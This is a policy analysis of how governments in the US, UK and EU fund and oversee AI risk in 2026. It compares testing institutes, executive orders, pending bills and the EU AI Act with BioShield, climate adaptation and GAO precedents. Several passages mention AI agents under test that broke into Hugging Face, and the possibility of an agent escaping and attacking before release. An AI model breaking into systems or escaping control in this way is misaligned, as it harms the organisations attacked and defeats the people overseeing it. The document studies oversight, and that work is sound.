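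It is too early to conclude that the incidents did not lead to new federal funding. Katrina struck in August 2005, and in 2006 Congress passed an act that, according to Healy and Malhotra, reorganised FEMA and provided $3.6 billion for flood control. Californians approved $4.1 billion of flood-control bonds that November, after years of warnings about their levees. On that timetable, funding for AI might not come until the second half of 2027. But Katrina killed more than a thousand people and was in the news for months, while the agents at Hugging Face killed nobody. If voters and legislators respond mainly to visible suffering, an incident like this may lead to very little funding.

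The evidence so far supports some explanations more than others. Uncertainty about how much to spend held back CAISI's budget before the break-in, and nobody has published a costed plan since. Responsibility for the risks has become clearer in both countries, but this has not led to much funding in America. The voter explanation remains largely untested because few voters know what CAISI is.

### Doubt or neglect?

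All five explanations assume that legislators should have paid. A sceptic would say that many of them heard the warnings, found them weak, and sensibly spent the money on something else. The break-in happened during a test, and investigators could reconstruct much of it afterwards. AISI's own directors said they were highly uncertain. Nobody has shown that another $16 million for CAISI would prevent an attack, and NIST's AI programme hadn't committed all the money it already had.

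This is a serious argument, and an unchanged budget is equally consistent with doubt and with neglect. The reasons legislators give can help show which it is. A legislator who has weighed a proposal can usually say what was wrong with it and what evidence would change the decision. The administration has given a reason for cutting CISA, so that cut looks like a judgement, whether or not it is a good one. By contrast, the British government was neglectful before Covid-19, because it accepted that social care would struggle in a pandemic and still failed to fix the problem.

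Cheap measures are a better test of whether doubts about AI risk explain the lack of action, because they are worth funding even if an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Offline backups also protect a hospital from ordinary criminals, and an agreed list of whom to call in an emergency costs almost nothing. A legislator who doubts only the catastrophe should support both. If Congress and ministers fail to adopt even these measures, doubts about AI can't be the main reason.

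Researchers could also adapt Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor's survey experiment on state legislators to AI. They could randomly assign legislators to receive a summary of independent test results, a costed plan, a poll of their own constituents, or nothing. If the test results raised support for funding, the legislators had doubted the danger. If the costed plan raised support, they had doubted the remedy, and if only the poll did, they had been worried about votes.

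So far, Congress seems to have held back funding more because it doubts the remedy than because it doubts the danger. Obernolte wanted more money for CAISI but wouldn't press for it without a basis for the amount, and Senate appropriators asked the Treasury what it was doing before offering it more. The case that Congress is neglecting the risk would be much stronger if CAISI published a list of the tests it would run at each level of funding and Congress still left the budget at $10 million without giving a reason.

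## Oversight: when findings bind developers and governments

A bigger budget would let CAISI run more tests, but no developer would have to change a model because of the results. An assessor's power doesn't depend on its budget, and a restaurant inspector with very little money may still be able to close a kitchen. AISI has several times CAISI's budget and, according to Transformer, more than three times its staff, but it can't make a developer do anything either.

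Skill can make up for some of this. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported findings that the companies didn't credit, but AISI evidently gave them information they wanted.

Government oversight of developers comes in four strengths:

- **Voluntary access:** officials can test a model if the developer agrees.
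- **Mandatory access:** the developer must hand the model over, but may release it whatever the testers find.
- **Power to demand changes:** officials can order the developer to fix a fault, for example by strengthening the safeguards that stop a model from attacking hospital networks.
- **Power to stop:** officials can block a release or withdraw a model already in use.

| Arrangement | Strength | Position in early December 2026 |
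|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Voluntary access | Operating |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Voluntary access | Operating |
| President Trump's order of 2 June | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | In force, though its detailed framework was still unpublished in mid-October |
| American AI Security Act | Mandatory access and power to demand changes | Bill before two House committees |
| Frontier Act | Power to stop, if a catastrophe is imminent | Bill, introduced in July |
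| US export controls | Power to stop, on disputed legal grounds | Used against Anthropic in June |
| EU AI Act | Power to stop, backed by fines | Enforceable since 2 August |
| Regulator that British MPs want | Power to stop | Recommendation only |

American officials formally have little more than the access to new models that developers grant voluntarily. Yet they cut off users' access to one model about ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to do so.

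### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners. Nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence or permit. The order also depends on "the availability of appropriations", so it gave several agencies more work without additional funding.

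The 30 days were a compromise. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that Trump cancelled a signing in late May because he feared the order would hurt America in its competition with China.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and an official told CBS News that month that they had finished it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that skips the review has broken a promise, or whether officials who ask for more than the review allows have exceeded their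 own rules.

### Mythos and Fable

In the second week of June, the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the step "chaotic". Officials relied on export controls, which restrict what people abroad, and foreigners at home, may receive. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review calls those rules a possible "strained fit". A category covering the models themselves might have worked better, but in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the Biden administration rule that would have created one.

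CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier. Transformer writes that these tests "seem to have had little influence", but this is its own inference from the list of people who fought over the decision. The article cites two unnamed sources on CAISI's current role, but doesn't attribute any account of the decision to them.

Some surrounding details support the inference. Transformer relays a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them is from CAISI. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a separate Transformer commentary, called the Fable decision arbitrary and said that a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted it. But Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and he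 could have persuaded one of the people who then argued over the response. It is fairly safe to say that no rule required anyone to consult CAISI's results, but someone may still have done so.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Critics with quite different politics concluded that the framework was not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary" approval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

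An analysis in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a real permit system that had no statute behind it. OpenAI could presumably have refused and sued, but refusing might have been expensive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Anthropic was suing to overturn the label. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may treat a government request as mandatory.

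The American government has a kind of power to stop AI developers, but that power comes with no published threshold, written reasons or obvious route of appeal. Officials can use it without reading the test results.

### What Congress might require

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before a first release and after any substantial change, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

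If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects companies from an agency that never finishes, but it also makes the strength of the law depend on the NSA's budget. Suppose a review takes one team 45 days, and developers submit 20 models or major updates a year. Each team can finish eight a year, so with two teams, four would reach the public without a completed review. An administration that disliked the law could weaken it without repealing it by hiring only one team.

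The timing of the review is a bigger weakness. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, so a check shortly before release would have come too late. Developers now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so a law whose requirements begin at release misses much of the period in which a model could do harm unprompted.

The Frontier Act, from Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further in this respect. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. It would also create an under secretary to license independent organisations that assess developers. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's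 AI Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain a way to shut their systems down. The government could order the shutdown, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

"Imminent" could be a hard word to apply. An official would have to show that a catastrophe was close, using tests whose designers usually say they are highly uncertain, while the company's lawyers argued that it wasn't close.

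None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress doesn't pass before it ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Europe's powers

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of new general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce that risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide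 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers make the first assessment of their own models' systemic risks, and they don't need the Commission's approval before release. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to know how readily it will use them against a large American company. Even if the Commission removed a model from the European market, a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital.

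### "Guardrails for growth"

British MPs want the UK to have oversight powers closer to Europe's. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, praises AISI but points out that it is "not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Developers told the committee they wouldn't release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met that threshold.

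The committee names ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The right-hand column below applies each to the recurring example of an AI attack on hospitals.

| Gap | What it could mean for a hospital |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk | Nobody has said how much hacking ability is too much to release |
| No statutory access to models | A developer can refuse to let AISI test its model |
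| No independent verification of safety claims | The developer alone judges whether its safeguards work |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | An agent could escape and attack before anyone releases the model |
| No required safety evidence before release | The developer need not show that it looked for the danger |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Officials may never hear of an agent that tried to break in and failed |
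| No power to restrict or halt a model | Ministers can ask the developer to switch it off, and hope |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded |
| Inadequate liability and redress | The hospital may struggle to recover its losses |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An employee who knows of the flaw may keep quiet |

A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could make developers submit their safety claims to outside checks, halt dangerous training runs and tests, hold back or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks the developer can't control. A material change in a model's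 abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator seems wise, because developers may show their problems more freely to a tester who can't shut them down, and the regulator could still compel a company that stopped cooperating. The division also leaves the hardest question, how much risk is too much, to elected politicians, who have so far avoided answering it.

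The committee admits that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model out of British hospitals but couldn't halt a training run in California. A power to pause training would still cover Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but it might give the company a reason to train elsewhere.

By convention, the government has until about 18 January 2027 to reply, and it appears not to have done so by early December. Prime Minister Burnham gave some idea of what the reply might contain when he appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He wants developers to report incidents and accept independent checks, which covers two or three of the ten gaps. But he presented these as goals for an international "Manchester compact", which he hopes leaders will sign at a G20 summit in November 2027,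 according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The MPs had asked ministers not to let pursuing an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

### The case against compulsory review

A review delays each release, though engineers can work on the next model while the NSA tests the last one. If capability doubled every four months, a competitor that skipped a 30-day review would be selling a model about 19% more capable at any given moment, or about 41% if the review took 60 days. Delay also keeps the model from defenders, such as a hospital that might have used it to find flaws in its own network. The June order partly addresses this by giving selected partners access before the public.

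Developers fear that government testers will let their secrets leak, and the NSA is not well placed to reassure them. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England, spread using a hacking tool that the agency had reportedly developed and then lost. Testers can reduce the risk by running a model on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy, but this makes them more dependent on the developer's help.

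Passing a law with a 30-day deadline doesn't produce the skilled testers needed to meet it. Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, but the government is short of people too. Congress may be willing to pay for some of them. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in 2027, roughly $77 million more than in 2026, including over $60 million to hire for critical posts. Those employees would defend networks, though, so the NSA would still need its own reviewers.

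Stratfor warns that American limits on releases could hand Chinese companies a victory. A thirty-day review would matter a great deal if those companies are a month behind, but hardly at all if they are a year behind. A compulsory review might help American developers at home. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that it could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market and favour large, well-funded companies, which may be one reason OpenAI has asked for it.

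The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that voluntary testing by CAISI already gives the government time to spot threats, and that any choke point will become "a tool of political power" for later administrations. After Fable, the risk of political abuse is hard to dismiss. But it counts at least as strongly against the present arrangement, in which officials can restrict a model without having to meet a published standard. A statute could at least set a threshold and a deadline, require written reasons, and provide a right to go to court.

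Delay, leaks and rivalry are good reasons to keep reviews short, secure and limited to the most capable models, but not to leave officials without any lawful power over a model that their own testers find dangerous. The shortage of staff is different, because a review that nobody is competent to carry out would only give people false reassurance.

### Who checks the government

A government that has these powers can still fail to use them. In Britain, parliamentary committees have mostly been the ones to notice, and they have done so repeatedly. In May 2024, MPs worried that AISI couldn't get access to some models and wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate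 on AI, say MPs* reports that they also asked the government to say what would trigger legislation and to give Parliament quarterly reviews.

Labour won the election that July after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later, the LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that there was still no bill. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a bill and an independent oversight body with the power to impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said senior officials admitted to the committee on 13 October that the government still hadn't decided how or when to act (*House of Commons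 Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

British committees can embarrass ministers but can't make them legislate. To keep up the pressure, Byrne's committee will leave its inquiry open indefinitely, track the government's commitments and return to questions ministers haven't answered.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As chairs, they will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. The unpublished August framework would be a sensible place to start, though the White House might resist. Some of the incoming chairs are lobbying against a single select committee on AI because it would take work away from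 their own committees. If they succeed, several committees could hold hearings on the same incident while none of them follows up on a particular finding.

Auditors are better suited to that kind of patient work, but most of what they have examined so far is only related to it. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), came closest in December 2024, when it reviewed the first AI risk assessments that federal agencies had written for critical sectors such as health care and water. None of the assessments measured both how likely a harmful event was and how bad it would be. The GAO recommended better guidance, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to provide it. But President Biden's 2023 order on AI was what required the assessments each year, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The GAO can still add a neglected problem to its High-Risk List, which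 Congress watches.

The WannaCry investigation by Britain's National Audit Office is a better model for auditing the response to AI risk findings than the office's 2024 review of how departments were using AI. In October 2017, the office found that the health department had received warnings about cyberattacks a year before WannaCry but didn't formally respond until two months after the attack, although it had some work under way. The auditors could establish this because the warnings had dates and a named recipient. To do the same for CAISI's tests of Fable, an auditor would need to know who received the results, on what day, and what they decided to do.

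## Assessments that release or steer money in other fields

No American or British law releases money when officials find that an AI model is dangerous. In other fields, lawmakers have linked assessments to budgets in four ways: making a formal finding a condition of spending, requiring ministers to respond to a finding, feeding findings into a funding formula or a joint budget, and having auditors repeat a finding until someone acts on it. It is often hard to tell whether the assessment caused the spending, because a frightening event can prompt both.

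### A finding that opens a fund

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that hardly anyone catches, so Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004 to guarantee them a buyer. The health department can now promise to buy a vaccine or drug up to ten years before it is ready, but only for a threat that the Secretary of Homeland Security has formally recognised. Under the U.S. Code, the process runs roughly as follows:

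1. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents present a "material threat" to the population, serious enough to affect national security.
2. The health secretary assesses what exposure would do to public health, and decides whether a medical countermeasure, such as a vaccine or drug, is necessary.
3. If no suitable product exists, the two secretaries may ask the President to approve a public call for one. As far as practicable, they state the number of doses, the price per dose and the minimum standard of safety and effectiveness.
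4. The health secretary considers how much the national stockpile needs, whether a company could deliver it within ten years, and whether the product has any other significant market.
5. The health department notifies four congressional committees, including both Appropriations Committees, and pays for the product from a "special reserve fund".

The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* points out that the material threat determination is a yes-or-no judgement, separate from the Department of Homeland Security's periodic risk assessments. The Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't have to say how likely an attack is or what it would cost, so the determination can be used for a danger that nobody can put a probability on.

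A positive finding permits a purchase but doesn't require one. By 2014 the Department of Homeland Security had recognised 14 agents or groups of agents, and the health department had used the fund to buy products against five of them. It had bought nothing from the fund for the other nine, including plague and Ebola, although ordinary antibiotics work against several of them.

| Threat | What the fund had bought by 2014 | Cost |
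|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 28.75 million doses of an existing vaccine, and two treatments | $1.45 billion |
| Smallpox | 24 million doses of a vaccine for people who can't safely take the older one, and 1.7 million doses of an antiviral drug | $1.1 billion |
| Botulinum toxin | 200,000 doses of antitoxin | $476 million |
| Radiation | Four drugs that prevent or treat its effects | $235 million |
| Nerve agents | A drug that stops seizures | $58 million |

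The first contract failed. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Officials later told auditors that they had been 80% to 90% confident of success. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) found that this confidence was subjective, and that the vaccine was at such an early stage that even a large manufacturer could not realistically have met the timetable. Nobody knew at the outset what evidence the drug regulator would want before allowing emergency use. The regulator then refused to let a trial begin because the vaccine might be unstable, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006.

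Taxpayers lost little money, because the government had agreed to pay only on delivery. VaxGen kept about $2 million, which it had spent on security upgrades that the government required. But the country had waited two years for a vaccine that VaxGen never delivered. CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reports that, on the day of the cancellation, President Bush signed a law to revive the programme. The law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for much of the work between a laboratory discovery and a finished product.

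Congress put $5.593 billion into the reserve fund for ten years but later cancelled or moved $2.291 billion, about 41%. Most of the diverted money, $1.825 billion, went to BARDA's development work, where VaxGen's failure suggests it was needed. Another $304 million went to basic research and $137 million to pandemic flu. The health department had also been buying slowly, spending an average of $330 million a year when it could have spent $560 million, which left a large balance that was likely to attract people with other uses for it.

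Since 2014 Congress has funded the purchases year by year. It provided $255 million in the first year, less than half the yearly average it had authorised. Under current law, in any year when less than $1.5 billion is available for purchases, the health secretary must tell the appropriators how the shortfall will affect meeting the identified needs.

An official list of threats can also distort spending, because a company that sells a product against a listed threat has a strong incentive to keep sales going. Buntz (2021), in *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit*, relays a New York Times investigation which found that almost half of the national stockpile's budget over ten years went to Emergent BioSolutions' anthrax vaccine. The company had lobbied for the purchases, and little money remained for pandemic supplies. It had also received $700 million from the reserve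 fund, which is separate from the stockpile's budget. A 2014 bill would have required the Department of Homeland Security to review whether its old findings still held, but it did not become law.

In 2007 GAO found that anthrax vaccine worth more than $12 million had already expired, and warned that losses could exceed $100 million a year. The armed forces were using large amounts of the same vaccine, so GAO recommended that the two departments share one stock and use the oldest doses first.

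The programme has nevertheless produced products that people have used. *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024), by ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency that runs the programme, counts 39 products and more than $12 billion of funding. Doctors have given an Ebola vaccine from the programme to people in African outbreaks, and smallpox products to people at risk of mpox. These outbreaks were natural, whereas Congress had attacks in mind, and nobody can say how many attacks, if any, the stockpile has deterred.

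Congress appropriated the original $5.593 billion in the homeland security spending act for fiscal 2004, before it had passed the BioShield Act, so threat determinations under that Act could not have prompted the appropriation. The anthrax letters are a much better explanation. The determinations then steered the money towards particular products. Without a frightening event beforehand, the same legal condition might have existed with no money to release.

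### A finding that ministers must answer

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to assess the risks of climate change every five years and then publish a national adaptation programme, its plan for coping with dangers such as floods and heatwaves. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of advisers, reviews progress every two years, and ministers must reply publicly. The National Risk Register has no similar requirements for a plan, an independent review or a government reply.

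The results have been poor. Water Magazine's *Striking lack of climate preparation from Government, warns Climate Change Committee* (2023) reports that the committee found fully credible plans for only five of the 45 outcomes it examined. It did not find enough evidence for any of the 45 that the country's exposure and vulnerability were falling at the necessary rate.

The government published its third national programme that July. The Climate Change Committee concluded in its *Independent Assessment of the Third National Adaptation Programme* (2024) that the programme "falls far short of what is needed". The programme advanced only about 40% of the short-term actions on urgent risks that the previous risk assessment had identified. Activists challenged it in court as a breach of human rights and lost.

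The Climate Change Committee called Britain's preparations "inadequate" in *Progress in adapting to climate change* (2025). It gave the vast majority of outcomes the same low scores as in 2023 and did not rate delivery as "good" for any of them. According to Carbon Brief, the committee accepted that the new Labour government had inherited a weak programme but saw little evidence that it had changed course.

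UK ministers agreed in their *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* that the costs of inaction were "becoming increasingly apparent". The Act requires a reply but doesn't require the Treasury to pay for anything, so a department can agree with an entire progress report without changing its budget.

Ministers have never defined, in clear and measurable terms, what it would mean for the country to be well adapted to climate change, and the committee can't solve that problem by repeating itself. By contrast, the same Act sets legally binding limits on how much greenhouse gas Britain may emit over five-year periods. Carbon Brief reports that Baroness Brown, who chairs the committee's adaptation work, said in May 2026 that the country had made very strong progress on emissions since 2008. She was launching the committee's first "solution-focused"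 adaptation report, which suggests what the government should do about each need.

The binding limits probably explain part of the difference, but emissions also fell because wind and solar power became cheap and coal plants closed, and no similar change has made flood defences cheap. The Climate Change Committee calls better objectives and targets the vital first step for adaptation.

The cycle has not clearly caused any spending on adaptation, though the scores might have been even lower without it. It has produced a public record of failure that covers the same outcomes every two years, and Parliament has no such record for AI risk.

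### A finding that divides the money

Since 2007, American law has required the Department of Homeland Security to consider risk when it divides its main security grants among states and cities. FEMA, which runs the grants, scores places on threat, vulnerability and the consequences of an attack. Places with a higher share of the total risk generally get more money, though every state is guaranteed a minimum.

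A formula of this kind moves money without anyone having to win a new argument each year. Suppose the pot is $500 million and a city has 10 of every 100 points of risk, so it gets $50 million. If the assessors raise its score to 15 and leave the others alone, it has 15 points out of 105 and gets about $71 million. The assessment caused that increase, but the pot is still $500 million, so every other city gets a little less and the assessment has not increased the country's total spending.

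The formula's results also depend on choices that few people notice until grants change. In 2006, when the Department of Homeland Security was already scoring cities by risk, it cut New York City's main grant by about 40%, and its worksheet listed no national monuments or icons there. Two years later, congressional auditors found that the department was treating every state and city as equally vulnerable, so the formula gave no extra weight to places that were easier to attack. If it did score vulnerability properly, a city that used its grant well would become less vulnerable and could lose money the next year.

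Officials could score hospitals this way for their exposure to cyberattacks, including attacks by AI agents, since hospitals are numerous and roughly comparable. A formula would be much less useful for funding model testing, because there are only a few leading developers and one or two national testing centres that would receive the money.

### A finding with a price attached

A joint budget can show that total funding is too small, which a formula can't do. Since 2013 American law has required the health department to lead a five-year plan for medical countermeasures, with costs for research, purchase, storage and replacement. The latest, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), combines the needs of four parts of the department, including the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration. It is nearly a crosscut budget,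 but it leaves out the Pentagon's programmes.

The officials estimated a need of $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level the President proposed for 2026, it would fall $33.5 billion short, about half the need. They also wrote that appropriations had "never been sufficient" to meet all the requirements.

| Agency | Estimated five-year need | With funding flat at the 2026 request | Gap |
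|---|---|---|---|
| ASPR, for BARDA | $37.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $27.9 billion |
| ASPR, for the national stockpile | $8.2 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | $3.2 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| National Institutes of Health | $17.1 billion | $16.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Food and Drug Administration | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | None |

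This is much more useful to an appropriator than a general warning. It shows, for example, that BARDA accounts for 83% of the gap and that the drug regulator isn't asking for more money. It also identifies a bottleneck in moving products from BARDA, which develops them, to the stockpile, which is supposed to maintain them. Up to 11 more products should move by 2029. If the stockpile can't afford them and there are no other buyers, their makers may stop production, and the government would lose what it had spent on developing them.

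Appropriators may doubt these estimates because the officials calculated the need "without regard to competing priorities". The estimate for BARDA rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, and it is hard to believe that any agency could increase its spending nearly eightfold in a year. People who will receive the money also have an interest in a high estimate. The officials acknowledge that their figures don't replace the President's request, which has to weigh vaccines against other spending.

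The plan was also late. The law requires an update by 15 March every year, but the previous edition reached Congress in March 2024 and this one appeared in July 2026. By then, the first of its five years was over and the second had less than three months left.

There is little sign that the estimates have produced more money. The four agencies received $6.7 billion for this work in 2025, and the President requested the same for 2026. The previous edition, ASPR's *2023-2027 PHEMCE Multiyear Budget*, put the need at $71.1 billion and the gap at $37.9 billion. The gap has since narrowed by $4.4 billion, but this seems to be mostly because officials' estimate of the need fell by $4.2 billion. The comparison is rough because the editions cover different years.

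About 65% of the plan's estimated need is for emerging infectious diseases and for technologies that work against many threats, such as methods of making vaccines that scientists can adapt to a new virus. This lets planners estimate the cost of preparedness without knowing which threat will come. The approach fits AI unusually well, and people planning an AI budget would have the same reason to favour offline backups.

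### A finding that auditors repeat

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has kept a High-Risk List since 1990. It updates the list at the start of each new Congress, so the next edition is due in early 2027. GAO's *High Risk List* (2025) has 38 entries, each a government programme or operation that is seriously exposed to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that needs an overhaul. To judge progress, GAO looks for committed leaders, enough people and money, a plan, monitoring, and results.

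GAO claims this work saved almost $759 billion over fiscal years 2006 to 2024, or about $40 billion a year. About $84 billion of that came after the 2023 edition. GAO judged that ten areas improved and three got worse in the two years to 2025.

These figures deserve some caution, because GAO calculates them itself and can't know what agencies would have done without the list. More importantly, they measure savings, while preparing for a new danger usually requires more spending. An auditor can find billions in improper Medicare payments because Medicare is already enormous, but CAISI is too small for better management to save billions.

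By 2022 GAO had removed more than 40% of the areas it had ever listed, but some stay on the list for decades. Medicare has been there since 1990, and the security of government computer systems since 1997. Repeating a finding for almost 30 years keeps it visible, but also shows that agencies can tolerate the embarrassment of being listed.

The year 2000 computer problem was on GAO's high-risk list for a much shorter time, from 1997 to 2001. GAO's *High-Risk Series* includes it among its case studies. Officials knew what the fault was, could count the systems that had it, and faced a fixed deadline. An AI emergency has no set date, so AI is likely to resemble the cybersecurity entry more than this one.

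GAO attributes progress to congressional action, commitment from agency leaders, and active involvement by the White House budget office. If GAO is right, the list works mainly by giving powerful people a reason to cooperate. The 2022 global catastrophic risk law doesn't require the budget office to take part.

### Asteroids: a target with no money behind it

Planetary defence is the best test of whether Congress can get a programme funded by setting a goal. In 1998 it told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years, and NASA accomplished this, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. In 2005 Congress set NASA the much harder target of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region, by the end of 2020.

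The goal is clear, and NASA's progress can be measured because astronomers can estimate statistically how many such objects exist. But Congress did not provide the money, and for several years NASA kept spending about $4 million a year on the search. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences warned that the agency could not build the telescopes it needed, as Space.com reported in *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says*.

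NASA did not request its first substantial increase in planetary defence funding, to $20.4 million, until five years after the law, and it asked for $40 million in 2014. In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%*, Dreier (2023), who works for the space advocacy group the Planetary Society, concluded that the 2005 policy did not drive these increases. They coincided with the Obama administration's plans to send astronauts to an asteroid, which made finding asteroids useful to NASA's most prominent programme. Dreier's slides for the society summarise the pattern as "external events drive policy" and "internal events drive funding".

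A meteor may have helped bring in the later money. It exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. SpacePolicyOnline credits it with galvanising interest, and NASA created a planetary defence office in 2016. The meteor's effect is hard to separate from that of the astronaut programme because the two overlapped.

Even then, the search was short of staff as well as money. In 2014, one full-time employee was running NASA's search programme, according to NASA OIG, the agency's inspector general. Dreier wrote in September 2019 that NASA had found 40% of the objects by that January. Five years after the deadline, David, a Space.com columnist, put the figure at 44%. At that rate of increase, the search would need roughly another 70 years to reach 90%.

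The reason is mostly technical. Mainzer (2025), in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, told Congress that existing telescopes are not sensitive enough to spot enough asteroids while they are still faint and far away. NASA is now building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to do this. The Space Review puts its cost at $1.2 billion and its latest launch date at June 2028. That cost is about 300 times what NASA was spending each year when Congress set the target, so the original budget was too small to meet it.

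The target was still useful because the inspector general, the National Academy and outside advocates could measure NASA against it, and the agency now presents the telescope as a way of meeting it. People can cite a target for years until someone with a budget has a reason to use it. AI preparedness might not be able to wait 20 years, and anyone setting a target for detecting dangerous models would lack an estimate of how many there are to find, which astronomers have for asteroids.

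### A commission that drafted the laws

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went further than most assessors because it wrote draft laws alongside its findings. Congress created it through the 2018 defence authorisation act and asked it how the United States should advance AI for national security, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018). Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. They were much more concerned with staying ahead of China than with AI systems escaping control.

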